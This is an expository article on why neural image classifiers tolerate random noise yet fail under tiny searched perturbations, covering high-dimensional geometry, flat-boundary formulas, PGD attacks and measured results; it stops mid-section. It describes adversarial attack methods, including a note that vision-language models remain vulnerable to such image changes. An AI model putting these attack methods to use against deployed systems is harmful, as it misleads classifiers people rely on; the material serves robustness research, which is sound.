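# Robustness to random noise versus worst-case perturbations in neural networks

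## Random noise, worst-case perturbations and the geometry of many dimensions

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the numbers making up an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is how reliably the label stays correct when those numbers change a little. Researchers can measure robustness by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the classifier errs, or by searching for the smallest change that makes it err. The two measurements can give very different results. An ordinary network can label many images correctly under noise that nearly ruins the picture for a human viewer, yet mislabel the same images after changes too faint to see.

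Worst-case perturbations can reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise, even when both are held to the same size limit. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and let each color value change by at most 8/255 of its range. The network labeled 94.4% of the unaltered images correctly. Random changes within the limit lowered its accuracy to 91.3%, while changes found by search lowered it to 1.25%.

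### The discovery in 2013

The puzzle goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Much of their evidence came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each image consists of 784 gray values between 0 and 1. For a given image they wanted the shortest change δ that would give it some chosen wrong label. Solving this exactly was too hard, so they minimized a sum, c·|δ| plus the network's loss for the wrong label, and tuned the constant c until the label flipped. (The loss is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the network's output is far from the label in question.)

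For small networks with two hidden layers, changes found by search and averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to 0%. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value with standard deviation σ to every pixel, did far less damage. In the same networks, it caused no errors at σ = 0.1 and an error rate of about 5% at σ = 0.3. At σ = 1 the digits were hardly readable, but the networks still classified 51% of them correctly. A further experiment on test images compared the two kinds of change at equal size. The searched changes caused an error every time, while noise at σ = 0.06 gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, slightly above the roughly 2% on clean images.

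Szegedy and colleagues found the same behavior in larger networks. They altered a varied set of pictures so that AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, classified them all as "ostrich". Some of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different design or a separate training set, though much less often, so the effect is hard to attribute entirely to the accidents of one training run. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples and conjectured that they sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. This conjecture went well beyond the data, because the experiments had found an error close to each image tested but had established little about the shape of the region containing that error.

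*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that current vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are still vulnerable to small image changes found by search, as the networks of 2013 were.

### Error set, noise error rate and adversarial distance

An image with n numbers is a point in a space of n dimensions. The input dimension n is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colors) and 150,528 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 throughout.

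Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treat both kinds of robustness as properties of a single object, the error set E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. They assume that a perturbed copy of an image keeps the correct label of the original. That is safe for faint changes and questionable for digits nobody can read. For a correctly classified image x, two numbers then describe how E lies around it:

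- the noise error rate, μ = P(x + z ∈ E), where z is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ;
- the adversarial distance, r = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ ∈ E.

μ is the share of the noise that falls in the error set E, and r is the distance from x to the nearest error. A thin spike of errors reaching almost to x would make r tiny but hardly affect μ. Conversely, errors could cover a large share of the noise yet begin only at some distance from x. The definitions don't link μ and r, so any link must come from the shape of E.

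The edge of that shape is the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. For a correctly classified image, r is the distance to the nearest point on this boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) was an early attempt to define robustness to both adversarial perturbations and random noise. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) used a slightly different random quantity, the distance one must travel along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the label changes. They proved that for nearly flat boundaries this distance is longer than r by a factor of about √n.

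Probabilistic robustness is a measure between the average and the worst case. An image is probabilistically robust at tolerance ρ when the fraction μ of random perturbations that cause an error is at most ρ. The perturbations may be Gaussian, or uniform within some limit, and the choice has to be stated. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) and *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, instead use the term for 1 − μ.

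In Robey and colleagues' tests of their standard CIFAR-10 network, 86.4% of test images met the requirement at ρ = 0.1, 84.2% at ρ = 0.05 and 79.2% at ρ = 0.01. Against search, as above, 1.25% survived. For more than three quarters of the images, then, errors made up no more than about 1% of the permitted perturbations, but search still found one. Almost all of the drop occurs below ρ = 0.01, the smallest tolerance they tested. Even setting ρ = 0 would not quite close the gap, because a set of errors with no volume has probability zero but still counts in the worst case.

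### Two ways to measure the size of a change

The distance r depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any coordinate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using the maximum norm by pointing to how computers store pictures. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a change that is smaller than this in every coordinate.

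Distances in one norm do not convert directly to the other. A change with maximum norm ε can have any Euclidean length from ε to ε√n. Under the common maximum-norm limit of 8/255, the longest permitted change has Euclidean length 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for a 224 by 224 image. Neither norm is a good model of human vision. Most people would not notice if a photograph were shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift is a large change in both norms. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) accepts the norms as an adequate simplification when the permitted change is small enough. Distances below are Euclidean unless the text names the maximum norm.

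### Searching with the gradient, and training against noise or attacks

Search is much stronger than sampling because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of n slopes, one per coordinate, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list with a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once. The gradient gives a direction in 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions along which the loss increases, while a random trial shows only whether the network is right or wrong on one input.

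The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its step for the maximum norm as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) ).

L is the loss for the correct label y, and α is the step size. Each step moves every coordinate by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then returns the result to the permitted region around the original image. When the limit is on Euclidean distance, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points in the region because it can stall at a local maximum of the loss.

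Two training methods correspond to the two measurements. Noise training adds random noise to the training images and minimizes the average loss over the noise; Robey and colleagues trace it to work by Holmström and Koistinen in 1992. Ford and colleagues drew a fresh σ each time, uniformly between zero and a chosen maximum, so that their networks met weak noise as well as strong. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum. Mądry and colleagues state it as

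min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the expectation runs over the training data. In practice an attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum against the current network, the parameters take a step to reduce the loss on the result, and the cycle repeats. Goodfellow and colleagues, who used a cheaper one-step attack, likened the method to picking out the hardest cases among all the noisy copies of an image.

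### How long random noise is

In many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always moves an image by nearly the same distance, even though the noise density is highest at the original image. The squared length of the noise is a sum of n independent squares, each averaging σ², so it averages nσ². Because the sum has so many independent terms, their fluctuations mostly cancel. The length is therefore close to σ√n, with a typical deviation of about 0.7σ however large n is.

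For σ = 0.1 this gives a length of 5.54 for CIFAR-10, give or take 0.07, and about 39 for a 224 by 224 image. The chance that the CIFAR-10 noise is shorter than 5 is less than one in a trillion. Practically all samples lie in a thin shell around a sphere of radius σ√n centered on the image. Although the density is highest at the image, the region near it has so little volume that practically no samples land there.

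In these units, the MNIST noise at σ = 0.3, which caused about 5% errors, has length 8.4, since n = 784 and √n = 28. The changes found by search, which caused 100% errors, had an average length of roughly 1.7. Noise of a given σ almost always lands well outside the immediate neighborhood of an image, so its error rate is evidence about that neighborhood only if the error set extends inwards from there.

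### Why random directions miss

The explanation depends on direction as well as length. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, such as the one from an image to its nearest error. The squares of the random direction's components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. Its component along the fixed direction is therefore typically about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 image. The corresponding angles are about one degree and a seventh of a degree from perpendicular.

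Larger components are possible but extremely rare. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in fifty million has a tenth of its length along a chosen direction. This is a textbook result. Students prove in a UC Irvine exercise that, with probability at least 0.97, the angle between two independent Gaussian vectors in n dimensions differs from 90 degrees by at most a constant divided by √n. The University of Washington's *521 lecture 7* proves that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in n dimensions grows exponentially with n, so trying directions one at a time is a hopeless way to find a particular one.

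Noise of length σ√n has a typical component of σ√n × 1/√n = σ along any direction fixed in advance. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image 5.54 units, but only about 0.1 units along the direction of the nearest error, and half the time that component points away from the error. An attacker who knows the direction can move the image the full 5.54 units along it. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise called training with zero-mean noise very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples, because the noise's expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero.

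### What a search or a sample can establish

Neither r nor μ is directly available for a large network. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on r, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) notes, because the nearest error can be no further away than one already found, and it may well be nearer. Ford and colleagues give the example of a panda photograph on which noise of length about 31 caused errors 0.1% of the time. A search for one particular wrong label found an error at distance 0.189, roughly a tenth of one 8-bit gray level per coordinate. A search for any wrong label found an error at distance 0.024.

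It is hard to know how loose such bounds are in general. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an error exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from a common type of unit, so no known method handles every case efficiently. They could compute exact distances only for small networks, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. The best result from a pool of attacks overestimated the true distance in these networks by 2% to 5% on average, in the maximum norm. This suggests that attacks work well in combination, but it is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. Individual attacks can do worse. *AttackBench* (2024) compared many attacks under equal computing budgets and traced some of their failures to faults in the code. An attack's failure to find an error does not prove that none exists, so a poor search makes a classifier look more robust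 than it is.

Sampling has a milder problem, which is that it cannot rule out small error rates. The fraction of errors among N noisy copies is an unbiased estimate of μ, and standard statistics give its margin of error. But if the network classifies all N copies correctly, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that μ is below about 3/N. A thousand trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, three times the rate in the panda example.

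## The mathematics of a flat decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the adversarial distance r and the noise error rate μ both have exact formulas, and the gap between noise and search follows from a few lines of algebra. A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each of the n input numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and picks a label by the sign of the total:

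f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b.

The decision boundary of a linear classifier f is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the error set for a correctly classified image is the half-space on the other side of that surface. Neural networks are not linear, but a smooth boundary is nearly flat within a small enough region, so results for the half-space carry over to any network whose boundary stays nearly flat over the distances involved.

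### One random direction against the best one

The fastest way to change f is to move along w, the vector of weights, which is perpendicular to the boundary. A step of length t in that direction changes f by t‖w‖, so the boundary lies at distance

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

A step of length t at an angle θ to the weight vector w changes the linear classifier's output f by t‖w‖cos θ. If the nearest point on the boundary is a distance r away, the boundary is r/|cos θ| away along the line of the step. For a random direction in n dimensions, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√n, so the boundary is about r√n away. The factor √n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 color image.

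The distance to the boundary varies widely between random lines. If each line is followed in both directions, half of them meet the boundary within 1.5√n·r and one in a hundred meets it within 0.39√n·r. One in ten is so nearly parallel to the boundary that it meets it only at a distance of about 8√n·r or more.

The theorem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives explicit constants for the √n factor. It bounds the radius of the largest sphere around an image on which at most a fraction μ of the points get the wrong label. For a linear classifier and any μ below 1/12, this radius lies between √n·r/√(2 ln(2/μ)) and √n·r/√(1 − 12μ). At μ = 1%, the bounds are 0.31√n·r and 1.07√n·r. Calculating the radius directly for large n gives 0.43√n·r.

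The same work reports a test on real images, using a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. Every image was scaled to Euclidean length 1. On average, a change of length 0.08 found by a search flipped the label, while random noise had to reach length 0.97 before it caused 1% errors. The ratio is about 12, which matches the formula's value of 0.43 × √784 ≈ 12. Noise of that length exceeds 0.72, the average distance from one of these digits to the nearest digit of the other kind.

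The factor √n is a ratio, so it does not determine how small r is. In an artificial example from the same authors, r can be made arbitrarily small. Each picture contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. A tiny amount a is added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels labels every picture correctly, but its adversarial distance is a√n, and no error-free linear classifier has a larger one. With a = 0.1/√n, the distance is 0.1 for pictures of any size. The random noise that the classifier tolerates grows with n, and at n = 2,500 it is at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

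### Small changes to every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues made the corresponding calculation for a maximum-norm limit of ε. The most damaging choice moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All n contributions to f then push the same way, and they add up to

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the signs are random, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The total averages zero, and its typical size is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights are all 1 or −1, with ε = 8/255, worst-case signs shift f by 96 and random signs typically shift it by 1.7, which is again a ratio of √n.

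Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if the weights keep their average size as n increases, the shift grows in proportion to n, although no single coordinate changes by more than before. Many imperceptible changes to the input can therefore add up to a large change in the output. They demonstrated this on a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% after a sign-based change with ε = 0.25, one quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read digits altered by that much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents.

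The calculation shows that chosen signs change f(x) more than random signs typically do, by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. It doesn't prove that larger images are always easier to attack. An attack succeeds when ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |f(x)|, and |f(x)| may grow too if the added pixels carry information about the right label.

That ratio depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight over the coordinates. It is √n when all weights have the same size, about 0.8√n when the weight vector has a random direction, and 1 when the classifier depends on only one pixel, since then there are no contributions to cancel. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that the same ratio, up to constants, applies to noise drawn uniformly within a maximum-norm limit.

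They also analyzed other kinds of noise. For sparse noise, which changes a few pixels a lot, it is natural to limit the sum of the absolute changes, and the typical ratio rises to about √(2n ln n), or 222 for CIFAR-10. For Gaussian noise with correlated coordinates, the ratio depends on how much of the noise lies along w. Noise that varied only along w would be as damaging as an attack of similar length. The factor √n therefore applies to noise that has no particular relation to the classifier's weights.

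### From an error rate to a distance

Gaussian noise gives an exact link between μ and r. The noise's component along any fixed direction, including the direction of w, is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The other n − 1 components move the image parallel to the boundary and have no effect on the label. The classifier errs exactly when the component along w, measured towards the boundary, exceeds r, so

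μ = Φ(−r/σ), or equivalently r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, with Φ⁻¹(μ) negative when μ is below one half.

Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but it determines the typical length of the noise. Ford and colleagues, who later compared trained networks with this formula, point out that in three dimensions typical noise at σ = 0.1 has length 0.17, less than the distance to the error. For CIFAR-10 the typical length is 5.54, as found earlier, so at the same 1% error rate the noisy copies are about 24 times as far from the image as the nearest error.

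The noisy copies lie near a sphere of radius 5.54 around the image, and the decision boundary is a plane that cuts off 1% of the sphere's surface. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% has to pass very near the center. Here, its distance from the center is 4% of the radius.

Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly, because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so fast:

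| Noise error rate μ | r at σ = 0.1 | Noise length divided by r, CIFAR-10 | Noise length divided by r, 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 | 126 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 | 65 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion multiplies r, the distance to the nearest error, by only 2.6. For the nearest error to be as far from a clean CIFAR-10 image as a typical noisy copy is, the error rate would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which is too low to confirm by sampling.

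With more than two classes, the formula becomes a lower and an upper bound on r, the distance to the nearest boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has up to nine flat boundaries around an image, and its error set is the union of the half-spaces beyond them. The probability that noise crosses the nearest boundary is at most the total error rate μ, so r ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Noise is at least as likely to cross the nearest boundary as any other, so that probability is also at least μ/9, which gives r ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ/9). In the worked example, r is therefore between 0.23 and 0.31. With a thousand classes, the upper bound rises only to 0.43.

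### Searching in a few random dimensions

Fawzi and colleagues use the term semi-random noise for a case between a single random direction and a full search. The attacker looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. This is the random line from before when m = 1 and an unrestricted search when m = n.

For a flat boundary the result follows from the projection of w onto the subspace. Movement inside the subspace can use only that part of w, so the boundary lies at distance |f(x)| divided by the length of the projection. The squared components of w along n perpendicular axes add up to ‖w‖², and a random subspace contains m of the n axes. Its share of the total is about m/n, so the projection has length about ‖w‖√(m/n), and the shortest perturbation in the subspace has length about

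r√(n/m).

Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as one who can use them all. For CIFAR-10, that means 31 of 3,072 dimensions, and the perturbation is still less than a fifth as long as the one needed along a random line. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with a small r is vulnerable even to noise that is overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial.

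The estimate is also reliable unless m is tiny. For two classes and m of at least 250, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the true distance is within about 15% of r√(n/m) with probability at least 90%, whatever the value of n. The range is much wider at m = 1, because a single line can run almost parallel to the boundary. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) bounds the chance that the projection of w onto a random subspace is unusually short. For a 224 by 224 image and a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the projection should be about a tenth of w's length, and the chance that it falls below 9% of that length is at most about one in a thousand. A sharper bound in Fawzi and colleagues' proof puts this chance below one in a million.

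Restricting the search increases the required perturbation more in the maximum norm. If the attacker may change only m of the n pixel values, picked at random, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the absolute values of those m weights. This averages (m/n)ε‖w‖₁, so the permitted change per pixel must grow by a factor of n/m to compensate. For a random 1% of the pixel values, that factor is 100. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived both rules from a single formula, in which the permitted change in the ℓp norm must grow by a factor of (n/m)^(1 − 1/p) for any p above 1. They found that PGD attacks on trained networks scale in the same way.

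At m = 1, their maximum-norm rule gives a factor of n, whereas the earlier comparison of chosen and random signs gave √n. The results differ because changing one pixel uses only one weight, while random signs use every weight but most of the effect cancels out.

### How flat the boundary has to be

All of these results assume a flat boundary, and curvature can make random noise either more or less effective than they predict. If the correctly classified region is a ball centered on the image, every direction reaches an error at distance r, so a random direction is as effective as the best one. If the errors instead form a ball whose nearest point is at distance r, most random lines through the image miss it, and no amount of noise along those lines causes an error. The ball would need a radius of about 2n·r before a typical random line touched it.

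Fawzi and colleagues therefore limit the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side, and they keep the smaller of the balls from the two sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. Their condition is

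κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/n),

where ζ is at least 1 and approaches 1 as m grows. When it holds, and m is large, the shortest perturbation in a random subspace has a length between about 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(n/m), with high probability. For a classifier with many classes the condition applies to each nearby class's boundary with the correct class separately. Sharp corners where three classes meet do no harm.

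The factor m/n arises because a random search moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary. To get a distance r closer to the boundary, it covers about r√(n/m) in total. Over a distance s parallel to the boundary, a surface of curvature κ bends away from its tangent plane by about κs²/2, which here is κr²n/(2m). The flat calculation is a good approximation only if this bend is small compared with r, so κ·r must be small compared with m/n. At the limit of the condition, the bend is about a tenth of r.

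The condition is severe. Even with ζ = 1, a search in 1% of the dimensions requires every touching ball to have a radius of at least 500r. With r = 0.23 on CIFAR-10, that is about 116, and for a single random line the required radius is about 3,600. The two most distant images in the input space, all black and all white, are 55 apart. The theorem therefore covers boundaries that are nearly flat across the entire space of images. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a curved boundary can fail it and still show a gap close to √n. In the experiment with handwritten 4s and 5s, classifiers built on second- and third-degree polynomials had ratios of about 11 and 10, compared with 12 for the linear classifier.

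The condition is stricter than necessary partly because κ measures the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary. A random line drifts sideways in a random direction, so the curvature it meets is close to an average over all directions along the surface. A few sharply curved directions among thousands hardly affect this average, and bends towards the image partly cancel bends away from it. Recent measurements suggest that the difference between the sharpest bend and the average matters. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found both signs of curvature at every boundary point they examined in CIFAR-10 networks, and smaller curvatures within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

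Other researchers have replaced the condition with ones that are weaker or easier to check. Franceschi and colleagues require only that, within some distance of the image, the boundary lies between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r. The linear result then applies to each plane, and the true value lies between the two answers. The boundary may have kinks, as it does in networks built from piecewise linear units, and the result still holds if a small share of the points between the image and the boundary violate the condition.

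Dohmatob and colleagues place their conditions on the gradient of f rather than the shape of the boundary. The gradient must not be too small, and it must either change slowly from place to place or stay almost constant near each image. They then derive a lower bound on the share of images that an attacker can flip within a given subspace. The bound depends on f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the linear formula for r with the gradient in place of w, and on how much of the gradient lies in the subspace. Researchers can estimate both quantities from held-out images, whereas κ is very hard to measure in thousands of dimensions.

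### What a random draw can detect

A tester who doesn't know r might try to discover a nearby boundary by sampling. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often this works. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and the tester draws one point uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, with R at least r, the chance that the point lands beyond the boundary is at most

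½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

When the ball's radius is ten times the adversarial distance (R = 10r), the bound for CIFAR-10 is ½ × 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 1 in 10 million, and the exact chance is about 1 in 70 million. For a 224 by 224 image, the bound is below 10⁻³²⁸. Sutton and colleagues infer that the number of random perturbations needed to detect adversarial weakness grows exponentially with n.

Sutton and colleagues' bound depends on n, while the half-space formula does not, because the two results hold different quantities fixed. The bound fixes the total length R of the perturbation, so each coordinate's share of it shrinks as n increases. The half-space formula fixes σ, so the length of the Gaussian noise grows as σ√n. Substituting R = σ√n into the bound gives, for large n, ½e^(−r²/(2σ²)), which no longer depends on n. In the worked example with σ = 0.1 and r = 0.23, this is about 3%, against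 an exact error rate of 1%. When n is large, random sampling is therefore very unlikely to find an error at lengths that are a small multiple of r. It finds errors easily at lengths of around √n·r, though noise that large may be obvious to anyone looking at the image.

The bound for a single image does not show whether most images are in this position when a classifier is accurate. Sutton and colleagues built a simple model in which most are. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centers are 2ε apart, and the decision boundary is the plane halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its center. Almost every point therefore lies about ε from the boundary, on the correct side.

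Suppose the points are spread evenly through each ball, with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1. The theorems then guarantee an error rate below 1 in 10 million, and all but about 1 in 10 million points have an error within distance 0.2. Perturbations drawn at random from a ball of radius 0.2 cause an error at most about 2 times in 100,000. All the points share the same best direction of attack, so a perturbation that carries one point well past the boundary also causes errors on nearly all other points of its class.

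The paper extends the model to any data distribution and to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane with a slope that never exceeds some number L. The exponentially small term then applies only to points whose distance from the boundary is more than roughly L times the radius of the ball. If the perturbations are ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the slope must stay below about one tenth. As with the curvature condition, the boundary must stay close to its plane over the sideways distance that the noise covers.

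### When noise does reveal the weakness

Sutton and colleagues also found a case in which sampling works at any n. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half along a plane and gave each half to one class. The two classes touch along the cut but don't overlap, so a classifier that uses the plane as its boundary makes no errors on clean data. Most of each half-ball's volume lies near the flat face, so a typical point is only about 1/√n from the boundary. A random perturbation of length 1 also has a component of about 1/√n perpendicular to the plane. Because both distances shrink at the same rate as n grows, the noise keeps pushing a fixed share of points across the boundary.

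The paper proves that this share never falls to zero. For perturbations drawn from a ball of radius 1, its theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 12% in the limit of large n, and a direct calculation gives 25%. If the two halves are pulled apart so that every point is at least some fixed distance from the boundary, the error rate again falls exponentially with n. The paper concludes that random tests miss adversarial weakness because of the margin, the distance between typical points and the boundary.

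The gap in distance remains in the half-ball case. The perturbations have length 1 and the nearest errors are about 1/√n away, so an attacker who knows the direction needs a perturbation only about 1/√n as long. The change is in r/σ, the number of standard deviations between the image and the boundary. The noise has σ = 1/√n, so r/σ is about 1 for a typical point with no margin, and errors are common. With a margin of 0.1 on each side and n = 3,072, r/σ is above 5.5, and a tester could draw millions of noisy copies of an image without seeing an error.

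## Measured distances to error in trained image classifiers

Researchers can check the flat-boundary formulas on trained networks by measuring the distance to errors within random subspaces, or by counting how often random noise of a given length causes an error. The subspace distances agree with the formulas to within about 10%. Random noise causes errors much less often than attacks do, as the formulas predict, but far more often than it would if the boundary were flat and the attacks had found the nearest errors.

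### Distances within random subspaces

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues tested their rule that the shortest label-changing perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace is √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one in the whole n-dimensional input space. They used LeNet, a small early network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they searched for both perturbations on 1,000 images, drawing a new random subspace for each image. They divided the subspace length by the unrestricted length and then by √(n/m), so a result of 1 means exact agreement with the rule.

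For subspaces between a quarter and a hundredth of the full dimension, the averages lay between 1.00 and 1.10. VGG-19 averaged 1.04 at m = n/100, so restricting the search to a random 1% of the dimensions made the shortest perturbation about 10.4 times as long, compared with a predicted factor of 10. Individual images varied more, especially for LeNet on MNIST, where the standard deviation at m = n/100 was 0.34. A flat boundary would produce nearly the same spread. For m = 8, about 1% of MNIST's 784 dimensions, a direct calculation gives an average of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

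This design is a good test of the boundary's shape. Both lengths come from the same kind of search, so if the search overestimates them by the same factor, the overestimate cancels in their ratio. For the same reason, the ratio doesn't show how small r is. The experiment also didn't test ordinary noise, because the attacker still searched within each subspace, and even the smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for ImageNet.

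The rule also seemed to hold roughly for a subspace that was not fully random. Fawzi and colleagues built this subspace from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and it had one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding a combination of these words to a photograph, too faintly to see, made a network label it "pineapple".

Fawzi and colleagues took the close agreement as a sign that the boundaries of these networks curve very little. They could not estimate the curvature κ itself in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the input space, each containing an image, its adversarial perturbation and a random direction. In these slices, the boundary between any two classes was nearly straight, with sharp corners only where the regions of different classes met. The curvature they measured in one set of slices was small enough to satisfy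 their theorem's condition even at m = n/1000. However, the condition depends on the maximum curvature, which a slice can miss.

### Two thousand random draws per image

To test noise directly, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network to separate each pair. They attacked each image by computing the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and trying 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction. They recorded the shortest length that changed the label as the attack length. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the attack length, and counted the image as flipped if any of them changed its label. Because the images have 3,072 dimensions, almost every draw has a length close to the radius.

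The attack succeeded on about 90% of the correctly classified test images. Random noise changed the classification of 0.17% of these images at up to twice the attack length, 2.6% at up to five times and 41% at up to ten times. These figures are medians over nine of the pairs, and at ten times the attack length the results ranged from 6% to 45%. The three lowest came from bird against cat, cat against deer and deer against dog, the pairs with the shortest attacks.

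Even for images where some random perturbations change the label, most leave it unchanged. For a photograph of a cat with an attack of length 1.94, 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations at ten times that length changed the label. For a photograph of an airplane with an attack of length 0.39, only 4 did.

The gap was wider on larger images. Sutton and colleagues tested two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, on 20,480 color images of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack changed the label of 94% of the images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, while noise at ten times the attack length changed the label of only 2.5% of those. For VGG-19, the figures were 97% and 1.4%. Noise at five times the attack length or less caused almost no errors in either network.

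The theory predicts a wider gap for larger n, but not counts this high. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues observed that 2,000 draws at ten times r flipped 41 in 100 images. If the boundary were flat, each draw would have about a 1 in 70 million chance of flipping an image, so 2,000 draws should flip about 3 images in 100,000. Even the looser upper bound in their theorem is only 2 in 10,000.

The table extends this comparison, which is not in their paper, to the other noise lengths. Its last column gives the factor by which an attack would have to overestimate r for 2,000 draws to have an even chance of crossing a flat boundary.

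| Network and noise length | Share of images flipped | Flat-boundary prediction | Overestimate of r needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 2 times the attack | 0.17% | below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ | 8.2 times |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 5 times | 2.6% | below 10⁻²⁴ | 3.3 times |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 10 times | 41% | 0.003% | 1.6 times |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 10 times | 2.5% | below 10⁻³²² | 11 times |

### Why noise succeeds more often than predicted

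The number of classes cannot explain the excess. The CIFAR-10 networks each had only two classes, and therefore one boundary. ResNet-50 has up to 999 boundaries around an image, but none is nearer than r, so together they can raise the chance of an error by a factor of at most 999. The prediction in the table already includes that factor.

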